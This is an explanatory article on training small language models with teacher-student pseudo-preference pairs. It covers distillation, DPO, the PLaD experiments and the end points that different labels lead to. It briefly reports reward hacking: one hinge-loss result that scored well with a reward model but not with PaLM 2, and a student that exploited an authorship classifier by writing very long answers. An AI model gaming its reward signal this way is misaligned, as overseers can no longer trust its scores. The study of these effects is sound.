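# Teacher-student pseudo-preference pairs as a substitute for human preference labels in language model distillation

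## What distillation, preference labels and pseudo-preference pairs are

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, on the output of a larger and more capable one, the teacher. Large language models are slow and expensive to run, and for many jobs a small model that has learned the relevant behaviour can replace them. Usually the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the student trains to reproduce the answers. In a newer variant, the student trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and learns to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In ordinary preference training, a person decides which answer is better. Pseudo-preference pairs are labelled without human judgement, most simply by assuming that the teacher's answer is always better than the student's.

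### Distillation by imitation

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Anyone with full access to the teacher can train the student to match all these probabilities, which carry more information than the single token the teacher picked. If the teacher gives "big" 60% and "large" 35%, the student can learn that either word is suitable.

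Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, a paper on machine translation, called this word-level distillation and proposed an alternative that works on finished text. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible complete translations. There are far too many of those to sum over, so Kim and Rush kept just one per sentence. They trained a teacher, ran it over the training set with beam search (a procedure that looks for a high-probability output), and trained the student on the results as if they were ordinary reference translations. The loss is

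$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SeqKD}} = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) = -\sum_j \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j}),$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat{y}$ is the teacher's output, $\hat{y}_j$ is its $j$-th token and $p$ is the student's probability. This is sequence-level distillation, or SeqKD. On its face the approximation is crude: for German to English, the one translation they kept held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. It worked anyway. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

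With today's chat models, SeqKD mostly means fine-tuning a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. It has some well-known weaknesses.

One is capacity. The SeqKD loss penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so a student too small to copy the teacher everywhere ends up spreading its probability thinly. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, showed this on toy data. Their teacher was a distribution with several peaks over ten categories, and their student could form only a single peak. Under SeqKD the student smeared itself across all ten categories, including ones the teacher seldom chose. A better teacher does not necessarily help. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe scaling studies in which, for a fixed student and training budget,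 stronger teachers helped up to a point and then made the student worse. (Those studies measured next-word prediction during pretraining, so the turning point for chat models could be elsewhere.)

Access to the teacher can also be a problem. The companies that own the strongest models often sell only their text output, without the token probabilities or internal states. Researchers call such a teacher a black box. Word-level matching is impossible without the probabilities, and even with them it is awkward if the teacher and student split text into different tokens.

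The remaining weakness is that the student never trains on its own mistakes. During training it predicts each token after a stretch of the teacher's text, but in use it must continue from its own text, which may contain errors the teacher would not have made. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias, and Kim and Rush had noted that wrong predictions propagate forward in this way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) borrows a result from robotics-style imitation learning, that accumulated error can grow with the square of the output's length, but treats it as an analogy for language models and not as a theorem about them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *SODA* that SeqKD supplies only positive examples, so the student gets plenty of evidence about what a good answer looks like but none about which of its own tendencies to correct.

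Chi and colleagues tested SeqKD by fine-tuning five small chat models on GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and having GPT-4o grade the results. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student rose from 48.7 to 49.2 on held-out prompts from the same collection, where the teacher scored 51.7, and fell from 47.6 to 47.2 on Dolly, an outside set of instructions. Chi and colleagues describe SeqKD's gains outside its training data as marginal or negative. That is fair for the Qwen students but a bit harsh for the Llama ones, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama gained 3.6 points on the held-out prompts and 1.2 on Dolly. They also found that a 14-billion-parameter SeqKD student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than a student trained by their own method, but scored lower.

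If the developer has the teacher's weights, a direct remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher corrects it token by token. This isn't possible when the developer can only get text from the teacher. Preference training is a less demanding substitute, because one of the two answers in each pair can be the student's own.

### How human preference labels work

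Preference training came out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train the first ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, sample two answers to a prompt, and show both to a paid annotator, who says which is better. Many interfaces ask for a degree of preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a binary label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and both can be wrong.

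Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The data is still messy, because annotators work under time pressure from long instructions, and reasonable people disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the other things that sway people without making an answer better.

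To turn such choices into something trainable, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Each answer $a$ has a hidden score $r(a)$, and

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves these chances unchanged.

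A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. The standard design is a language model with a small layer on top that outputs one number for a prompt and answer. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over the annotators' comparisons, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The reward model can then score new answers without further human labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". In classic RLHF, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

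### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began from a known fact about the RLHF objective: for any scoring function there is a formula for the ideal trained model. Running the formula backwards gives the score in terms of the model,

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad g(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

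where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (a frozen copy of the starting point), and $Z(x)$ is a normalising quantity that nobody can afford to compute. But $Z$ depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. What is left is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_c) - \beta\, g(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

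Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and the model in training takes the place of $\pi$ inside $g$. The terms do the following:

- The first log-ratio, $g(y_c)$, measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began.
- The second log-ratio, $g(y_r)$, measures the same thing for the rejected answer. Subtracting it means that the loss falls when the chosen answer gains ground on the rejected one.
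- Dividing by the reference model's probability inside each $g$ makes this a measure of change. An answer that was already likely at the start earns no credit for it.
- The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method ties the model to its starting point. With a small $\beta$ the probabilities must move a long way before the loss gets low.
- The sigmoid turns the difference into a Bradley–Terry probability that the label is right, and minus the logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

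Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 5. The sigmoid's input is then 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7, its output is about 0.67, and the loss is about 0.40. At the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical, the loss is 0.69 for every pair.

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The more the model's implicit scores favor the rejected answer, the more weight the update gets, even when the label is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further, and that the lost probability goes to text outside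 the training pairs, with effects that researchers don't understand well.

This loss is useful for distillation because it needs only two texts and an order between them. It doesn't depend on who set the order or whether anyone read the answers.

### Pairs without a human comparison

The term "pseudo-preference pair" comes from *PLaD* (Zhang et al., 2024), which reported experiments on summarisation and dialogue. *PLaD* defines a pair as one answer sampled from the teacher, marked as chosen, and one sampled from the student, marked as rejected. More broadly, the term fits any preference pair ordered without a person comparing the two answers.

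SODA is close to the simplest possible version. Chen and colleagues sample one answer per prompt from the student before any fine-tuning, pair it with the teacher's answer, briefly fine-tune the student on the teacher's text, and then run DPO with the fine-tuned student as the reference model. The rejected answers show the student's own habits, which SeqKD lacked, but only as they were before training. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates preference training on fixed pairs from true on-policy methods because feedback from fixed pairs need not involve the current student.

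There are four common ways to rank a teacher answer against a student answer. A source label is based on which model wrote each answer. A reward-model label is based on which answer a reward model scores higher. A judge label comes from a general language model with written instructions for comparing or grading the answers. A human label comes from a person who read both answers, and makes the pair an ordinary preference pair.

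An invented case shows how they can differ. A parent asks for a one-sentence explanation, for an eight-year-old, of why the sky is blue. The teacher writes four accurate sentences about wavelengths and Rayleigh scattering. The student writes that sunlight has lots of colours in it and the air bounces the blue around most, so blue reaches your eyes from all over the sky. The reward model gives the teacher's answer 1.9 and the student's 0.9, because the annotators whose choices it learned from tended to like fuller answers. The judge is instructed to put the user's explicit requests first, so it prefers the student's answer because the teacher's has four sentences. The human annotator also prefers the student's answer, because they think a child would follow it and not the teacher's.

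| Label | What sets the order | Chosen answer | Where human judgement enters the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Which model wrote it | Teacher's | Nowhere |
| Reward-model label | Higher score (1.9 against 0.9) | Teacher's | Old comparisons of other answers |
| Judge label | A language model's verdict | Student's | The judge's instructions and its earlier training |
| Human label | A person's reading of both | Student's | This comparison |

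The two texts are the same in every row, but DPO would push the student in opposite directions depending on the label. With the source label or the reward-model label, it would train the student away from its own good answer and towards ignoring the word "one". Small changes could flip some of the labels. The judge might well have chosen the teacher's answer if its instructions had asked for the more informative answer, and a second annotator with a physics degree might have disagreed with the first.

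Source labels and reward-model labels depend on human judgement in different ways, as the last column shows, so it is misleading to group them together as "automatic", as people often do. A reward model has usually learned from human comparisons, and PLaD used a public one trained mostly on them. Labelling a new pair with such a model requires no new human work, but it reuses judgements that people made earlier about other answers, often for another purpose. (Some reward models learn from AI verdicts instead, which makes the human contribution less direct.) A source label uses no human judgement to order the pair. The teacher may well have gone through RLHF, so human preferences can still reach the student through the way the teacher writes, but they don't determine which answer is labelled as better.

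This affects the kind of error to expect. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Source labels look like the extreme case of low noise and high bias. Two annotators may disagree on the sky question, and asking five more would help. But the authorship rule gives the same answer every time, so its errors are systematic. They occur on exactly those prompts where the student did better.

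Pairs can be uninformative even when every label is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the pairs may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal and little about subtle truthfulness. Pairing a very strong teacher with a very weak student makes the source label more likely to be right, but may also make it less informative.

Chen and colleagues call a small student's unaided answers "almost strictly inferior" to those of a frontier teacher. PLaD makes the same assumption, that greater capacity means better answers, but Zhang and colleagues concede that it might fail once the student is very carefully trained. The assumption also has to hold for each prompt, which is a stronger requirement than the teacher being better on average.

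## The PLaD experiments on summarisation and dialogue

Zhang and colleagues relied on this assumption for every pair they built, then measured whether training on those pairs made students better at summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. The students improved by a useful amount on summarisation but only a little on dialogue. The paper also includes an experiment on "real" preference pairs, which is easy to mistake for a comparison with human labels.

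### The algorithm and its two losses

PLaD gives three reasons for moving away from imitation: limited access to the teacher, limited capacity in the student, and miscalibration. A language model's most probable answers are often not its best, and a student that copies the teacher's text inherits this problem. Training on pairs addresses this problem directly, because the loss compares the probabilities the student assigns to a better answer and a worse one.

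The method has four steps:

1. Split the task's training data in half. Fine-tune the teacher and the student on the first half, where every prompt comes with a target answer.
2. Give both models the prompts from the second half (the distillation set) and sample one answer from each.
3. Mark the teacher's answer as chosen and the student's as rejected, whatever they contain.
4. Train the student on these pairs with a loss that ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one.

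As in SODA, the rejected answers stay fixed once training on the pairs begins. Other researchers later tested whether the student needs to write the rejected answers. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

They tried two losses in step 4. The simpler one is a ranking loss of the hinge type:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; \beta - \log P(y_c \mid x) + \log P(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

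$P$ is the student's probability, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. The constant $\beta$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's log-probability must exceed the rejected answer's, so it differs from the $\beta$ in DPO. The main experiments set it to 1. Suppose the student gives the teacher's summary a log-probability of −40 and its own summary −30. The loss is 1 + 40 − 30 = 11, and training can reduce it by making the teacher's summary more likely or the student's less likely. If the log-probabilities reach −33 and −34, the teacher's summary is about 2.7 times as likely as the student's, the loss is zero, and the pair has no further effect.

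DPO's loss starts at the same value for every pair, whereas the hinge loss, which has no reference model, starts high wherever the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's wording. This is probably true of most pairs, since the student wrote the other answer. Later in training, DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart with diminishing force, whereas the hinge loss stops. Stopping may be a useful safeguard, since *DistiLLM-2* (2025) reports that DPKD, a related method that runs DPO with the teacher as the reference model, often made students produce degenerate text.

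The second loss replaces the fixed lead with one that varies from pair to pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)] - \log P(y_c \mid x) + \log P(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

The score $s$ measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, using the student's own internal representations of the two. If the teacher's answer is much closer to the reference than the student's, the loss requires a bigger lead. Zhang and colleagues reverse this in their main text, where they write that the loss penalises the student when the two scores are too close. In the formula, close scores reduce the required lead, as their appendix correctly explains.

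Both losses come from *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022), where the chosen answer was always the one closer to the target, so its required lead was positive. PLaD always chooses the teacher's answer, although the student's will sometimes be closer to the reference. In those cases the required lead is negative, and the margin loss lets the student keep slightly preferring its own answer. The margin loss therefore uses the reference text to weaken some of the preference labels that PLaD assigns by authorship.

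This seems inconsistent with the description of the distillation set, which Zhang and colleagues say has no target outputs. The set is half of an ordinary training set, so the targets existed, which probably explains how they could be used. A developer who has only prompts could use only the ranking loss, but would lose very little, since the two losses differed by at most 0.44 points of win rate across two model families and two tasks. Zhang and colleagues used validation data to choose the loss for each setting, and the best-known result, for LLaMA-2 on summaries, used the ranking loss. Even the weaker of the two losses beat every rival method in all four settings.

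PLaD's printed losses also lack two features that one might expect, length normalisation and a term that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. The 2022 method included such a term. Removing it did little harm in Zhao, Khalman and colleagues' own tests, where the average improvement in overlap with reference texts fell from about 4.1% to 3.5%, but both answers in their pairs came from the model in training. Zhang and colleagues credit length normalisation in their conclusion, but neither formula includes it. Without it, a longer answer tends to have a lower log-probability because it contains more tokens. The omission would matter less here than usual, since LLaMA-2 teachers and students wrote summaries of similar length, 25.5 and 27.2 words on average.

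### What the students gained

The summarisation dataset, TL;DR, comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and contains Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. The dialogue dataset, Anthropic-HH, comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Zhang and colleagues used only its helpfulness data. They had about 56,000 prompts for distillation and 12,000 for testing from TL;DR, and about 58,000 and 6,600 from Anthropic-HH. They distilled a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 teacher into a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 student, and a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo teacher into a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo student.

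Their main measure was the share of test prompts on which a public reward model scored the student's answer above the target. They describe the targets as human-written, which is true for TL;DR but can't be for Anthropic-HH, because models wrote all the replies in that dataset and crowdworkers picked the better of two. The target is presumably the reply that the crowdworker picked. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the picked replies as targets when they trained on the same data in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, and the two papers share two authors. This would help to explain why even the LLaMA-2 teacher won only 27% of the time, since it was compared with replies that came mostly from 52-billion-parameter models and that a person had already preferred to an alternative. It would also mean that human choices shaped the first half of the training on dialogue,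 before PLaD's annotation-free pairs were used.

Besides SeqKD, the baselines included f-distill and MiniLLM, which train the student on the teacher's probabilities using distance measures other than the standard one.

| Setting | Initial student | SeqKD | Best baseline | PLaD | Teacher | Share of gap closed by PLaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, TL;DR | 33.42 | 37.92 | 38.35 (f-distill) | 40.46 | 45.28 | 59% |
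| LLaMA-2, Anthropic-HH | 25.63 | 26.24 | 26.61 (MiniLLM) | 27.74 | 26.95 | 160% |
| GPT-Neo, TL;DR | 11.51 | 13.18 | 13.73 (MiniLLM) | 14.76 | 15.35 | 85% |
| GPT-Neo, Anthropic-HH | 8.73 | 9.25 | 9.81 (MiniLLM) | 10.38 | 15.52 | 24% |

The last column divides the student's gain by the distance between the initial student and the teacher. For LLaMA-2 on TL;DR, that distance is 11.86 points. PLaD gained 7.04 of them (59%) and SeqKD gained 4.50 (38%). For a developer who can only buy the teacher's text, the comparison with SeqKD is the most relevant, and PLaD led it by 2.5 points on summaries and 1.5 on dialogue.

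Zhang and colleagues give one figure per method and no error bars, but the test sizes allow a rough estimate of how much could be chance. With 12,000 prompts, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 0.45 points. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 0.6 points, or probably a bit less because both models answer the same prompts. PLaD's lead of 2.1 points over f-distill is more than three times that. With 6,600 dialogue prompts, the standard error of a difference is nearer 0.8 points, so the lead over MiniLLM is only about one and a half standard errors, and the student's 0.8-point lead over its own teacher is about one. Zhang and colleagues call that last result impressive, but it could easily be luck. The 160% figure could be too, since the gap it refers to is only 1.3 points. These estimates leave out variation between training runs, which might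 add as much uncertainty again.

The GPT-Neo results follow the same pattern, with PLaD leading by a little over two standard errors on TL;DR and about one on dialogue. The consistency across all four comparisons is some evidence for PLaD, but the case that it beats other distillation methods rests mostly on summarisation.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by the strength of the teacher. On TL;DR the reward model preferred the teacher's answer to the student's on 65% of prompts for LLaMA-2 and 61% for GPT-Neo. On dialogue the figures were only 54% and 55%, so by the reward model's judgement, labels that always favour the teacher would be wrong nearly half the time. The gains from PLaD were 7.0 and 3.3 points on TL;DR and 2.1 and 1.7 on dialogue. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on four settings that differ in other ways too. It also doesn't account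 for why the GPT-Neo student closed only a quarter of the gap to its teacher on dialogue, where the teacher beat the targets nearly twice as often as the student did.

PLaD's gain on summaries doesn't come from length, which is a common way to raise a reward model's score. Its LLaMA-2 student averaged 26.0 words per summary, slightly fewer than before training. It also led the other methods in every length range, by the most among summaries of 20 to 30 words. All the methods improved as the distillation data grew from 5% of the prompts to the full set, and PLaD improved most steeply. PLaD also worked on another architecture, raising a T5-large student from 36.67% to 44.46% on TL;DR with a larger T5 as its teacher. Results were mixed on ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap with the reference. PLaD led on two versions for LLaMA-2 summaries but trailed both f-distill and SeqKD on the version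 that counts single words.

One example illustrates what the win rates measure. A Reddit user lost a basketball video game, kicked his desk and killed his graphics card, just before he needed the computer for important design work. Before PLaD, the student's summary said that the graphics card would "only boot with the integrated one", which is garbled because the computer is what boots. After PLaD, the summary got this right and mentioned the lost game, but dropped the design work. Zhang and colleagues present this as a clear improvement, though a reader could reasonably disagree, since the design work is why the accident mattered.

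### The experiment on "real" pairs

Zhang and colleagues didn't train any students on human preference labels, so their experiments don't show what a developer loses by doing without annotators. Measuring that loss would require training two groups of students on the same prompts and pairs of answers, one with source labels and the other with human labels.

For their experiment on "real" preference pairs, Zhang and colleagues scored both answers in each teacher-student pair with a reward model and reordered the pair by score, which changed it only if the student's answer had scored higher. They then varied the mix of reordered and original pairs for both model families and both tasks. Win rates rose slightly as the share of reordered pairs grew, most noticeably for LLaMA-2 on TL;DR. The researchers called the gain marginal and weighed it against "additional human annotation costs", although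 the experiment used no human annotation. Reordering instead required computation to run a reward model, as they acknowledge in their limitations section.

The experiments compared source labels with reward-model labels. The design suits that comparison because the texts stay the same and only their order changes, but it can't show how much human labels would add. The only reward model the paper describes is OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, which was trained on human comparisons from several datasets, including the sources of both tasks. It matched the human choice on 71.47% of held-out summary comparisons and 69.25% of the Anthropic ones. Human agreement can also be low, as Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their own researchers and their crowdworkers. Annotators who read the teacher-student pairs might have reversed many of the reward model's labels,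 and the effect on the student could have been larger or smaller.

The reward model that reordered the pairs also appears to have scored the finished students. If so, the students trained on reordered pairs had an advantage, because they were trained on the same preferences used to score them. Their small gain despite this advantage mildly favours source labels, at least on the reward model's scores, though human readers may rate the outputs differently.

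Liu, Zhao and colleagues found such a disagreement between a reward model and human raters. They trained T5 models on TL;DR with DPO, using either existing human-labelled pairs or the model's own summaries ranked by a reward model. When scored by that same reward model, the model trained on its labels had a win rate of 89%, against 84% for the one trained on human labels. But when human raters chose the best of three summaries, they picked the model trained on human labels 21% of the time and the one trained on reward-model labels 10% of the time. A third model, trained on more carefully sampled pairs, took 48%. On Anthropic-HH, the human ratings matched the reward model's scores. The pairs in this study differed in their texts as well as their labels, so it doesn't isolate the value of a human label. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on a reward model to test whether reward-model labels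 are nearly as good as human ones.

The PLaD experiments could have included some kind of human-labelled arm without any new annotation. Every prompt in Anthropic-HH comes with a human choice between two replies, and Bai and colleagues had collected about 118,000 such comparisons for helpfulness alone. Human labels also existed for TL;DR, and *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) trained a T5-large model on 64,000 of them with the same hinge loss, plus a term that kept the model close to the reference summaries. The model's win rate against the references rose from 44.96% to 82.92%, while PLaD's T5-large student gained less than 8 points on the same task.

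Human labels cannot be credited with all of that difference. In *SLiC-HF* the judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the model it was judging, and the average summary grew from 24 words to 41. The win rate also depends heavily on the judge. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained T5-large in almost the same way, their reward model gave it a win rate of 87%, while PaLM 2, a general language model, gave it 61%. The pairs also contained other models' summaries, so the labels were not the only change. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human labels would add only a little to PLaD.

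### A second judge, and figures that do not match

Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the grading with GPT-3.5-turbo, which had not learned as directly from the reward model's training data. For LLaMA-2 on TL;DR, the initial student scored 31.69%, f-distill 37.42% and PLaD 38.17%. PLaD's gain over the initial student was 6.5 points, close to the 7.0 under the reward model. Its lead over f-distill, the best alternative, fell from 2.1 points to 0.75, which is about one standard error if GPT-3.5-turbo graded the whole test set. PLaD therefore improved the student under both graders, but its lead over f-distill was convincing only under the reward model.

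The hinge loss calls for some extra caution, because Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that on TL;DR it produced higher scores from their reward model but lower scores from PaLM 2 than other losses did, which they called reward hacking. PLaD is less exposed to this problem because source labels don't depend on a reward model. The reward model may still have had some influence, since Zhang and colleagues chose the teacher's checkpoint by its win rate.

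Some of the figures in this second comparison are also wrong, or at least mislabelled. The table is supposed to cover LLaMA-2, but the reward model's teacher-student win rates, 60.80% and 55.23%, are the GPT-Neo figures from the main results. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the table that GPT-3.5-turbo, at 63.81% on TL;DR, favoured the teacher more often than the reward model did. The reward model's LLaMA-2 figure is about 65%, so GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the teacher slightly less often. In the dialogue half of the table, the baseline marked as MiniLLM has a win rate of 26.24%, which is SeqKD's score in the main results, where MiniLLM scored 26.61%. Using the lower number increases PLaD's lead from 1.1 points to 1.5. These errors don't affect the main results, but the main table is the better source for LLaMA-2's teacher-student win rates.

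### Later use and stated limitations

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, used PLaD as a baseline for their own method. "To ensure fairness", they replaced its pseudo-preference pairs with the datasets' own preference pairs, so they tested PLaD's loss without its pseudo-preference pairs. Across four students and two preference datasets, PLaD had a lower win rate than SeqKD in seven of the eight combinations on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with GPT-4 as the judge, though some of the gaps were under a point. This suggests that the loss alone offers no advantage over SeqKD. It doesn't show whether PLaD's original gains would replicate on general instructions, since Zhang and colleagues tested only summarisation and dialogue.

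Zhang and colleagues list three limitations. The first is the extra computation, because both models have to answer every prompt in the distillation set before preference training can start. The second is that accurate ranking may require a reward model, which adds more computation. The third and most serious is the assumption behind the source labels, which they acknowledge could limit the student's performance. They suggest iterative methods as future work. Fresh answers from the improved student would update the rejected half of each pair, but the same teacher would be less likely to produce better ones.

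## What the mathematics says a student learns from each kind of label

PLaD justified its source labels by assuming that the larger model writes better answers, but the loss does not use this assumption. DPO trains the student on ranked pairs of texts, and what the student learns depends on how often each text is ranked first. With source labels, this depends on which answers the teacher writes more often than the student does, and with reward-model labels, on the scores.

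Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, proved a formula that covers both cases. Take any two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt. A student $\pi^*$ that has fully minimised the DPO loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times \left(\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

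where $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that the label puts $a$ first when the two answers meet. In words, the student's final odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the label odds, with the label odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, that is the tenth power.

### Two kinds of label, two end points

Let $p_T(y)$ be the probability that the teacher writes answer $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the probability that the model supplying the rejected answers does. With source labels, a pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected turns up with probability $p_T(a)\,p_R(b)$, and the same two texts turn up in the opposite order with probability $p_T(b)\,p_R(a)$. The label odds are therefore

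$$\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)} = \frac{p_T(a)\,/\,p_R(a)}{p_T(b)\,/\,p_R(b)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score $r(y) = \log\big(p_T(y)/p_R(y)\big)$ plus a constant. The logistic loss has trained a classifier that tells the teacher's text from the rejected text, and an answer's score measures how strongly it points to the teacher as its author. Statisticians have long used classifiers this way: *BSO* (2026) lists logistic regression among the classical methods for estimating the ratio of two distributions from samples. Putting the score into the formula gives

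$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_T(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Answer quality does not appear in this result. If the teacher and the student make the same factual error equally often, the ratio is one and the pairs don't discourage the error. If the teacher opens with a compliment more often than the student does, the pairs reward compliments. The chosen answers don't have to come from a model better than the student, because only the contrast between the models that wrote the two answers matters. A theorem on "delta learning" makes this precise for a simple classifier. One experiment in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* used a separate, frozen authorship classifier as the reward for a student. The student began to exploit the classifier after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

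Now suppose a reward model with scores $r(y)$ labels the same pairs, choosing at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The label odds are $\exp(r(a) - r(b))$, and the ideal student is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

the solution of the RLHF objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Neither $p_T$ nor $p_R$ appears. The authors of the answers affect which comparisons take place, but not the end point. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) confirms that DPO's gradient is zero at this point whatever distribution the answers came from, but stops short of calling it a global optimum. It is one, because the student's implied preferences match the label probabilities exactly and the loss cannot go any lower. It may not be the only one, though. If the pairs never compare some answers, many different students achieve the same loss.

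Developers usually mark the higher-scoring answer as chosen every time, as Zhang and colleagues did when they reordered PLaD's pairs. The label odds are then infinite, so the ideal student would give all its probability to the top-scoring answer, even if the next answer scored only slightly lower.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The teacher writes A 60% of the time, and the student writes A 50% of the time. The untrained student supplies the rejected answers and also serves as the reference model.

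Half of all pairs have no effect because the two models write the same answer. The teacher writes A and the student B in 30% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 20%. When the answers differ, the source label therefore marks A as preferred 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. The reference odds are even, so with $\beta = 1$ the student finishes with odds of 1.5 and writes A 60% of the time, as the teacher does. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, and the student writes A about 98% of the time.

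If response A uses bullet points and response B gives the same information in prose, the student learns the teacher's slight preference for bullet points as something close to a rule.

If a reward model labels the same texts instead and scores B about 0.4 points higher, it picks B in 60% of comparisons. The student now favours B, writing A 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 2% with $\beta = 0.1$.

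SODA's reference model is the student after a warm-up, which fine-tunes it on the teacher's text, but the rejected answers come from the original student. Suppose the warm-up raises the student's share of A from 50% to 55%. Its odds are then 1.22 and the label odds are still 1.5, so with $\beta = 1$ the final odds are 1.83 and the student writes A 65% of the time. The student overshoots the teacher because the warm-up closes part of the gap and training on the pairs then corrects for the whole original gap. Sampling the rejected answers from the warmed-up student would avoid this at $\beta = 1$.

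| Labels | Reference model's share of A | Final share, β = 1 | Final share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| Reward model favouring B | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| Source | 55% (warmed up) | 65% | 99% |
| Reward model favouring B | 55% (warmed up) | 45% | 2% |

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the reference model already writes the chosen answers, as it would after a perfect warm-up. It derives the distribution that the rejected answers should come from for DPO to reach a given target. In the two-answer example, suppose the student has caught up with the teacher and writes A 60% of the time, and the target is 70%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected answers should come from a model that writes A 58.9% of the time. Using rejected answers from the original student, which writes A 50% of the time, would push the trained student to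 99%. If the target is the teacher itself, the rejected answers should also come from the teacher's distribution, and the pairs then carry no information.

Chen and colleagues describe SODA's result as approximately the teacher's distribution, but the ideal end point of their recipe, three epochs of warm-up followed by DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, is well past the teacher. Several of their students outscored the teacher. On one outside set of instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 51.6 and the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 49.7. The student may have overshot the teacher in a direction that GPT-4o rates highly, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish this.

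### Why real training stops short

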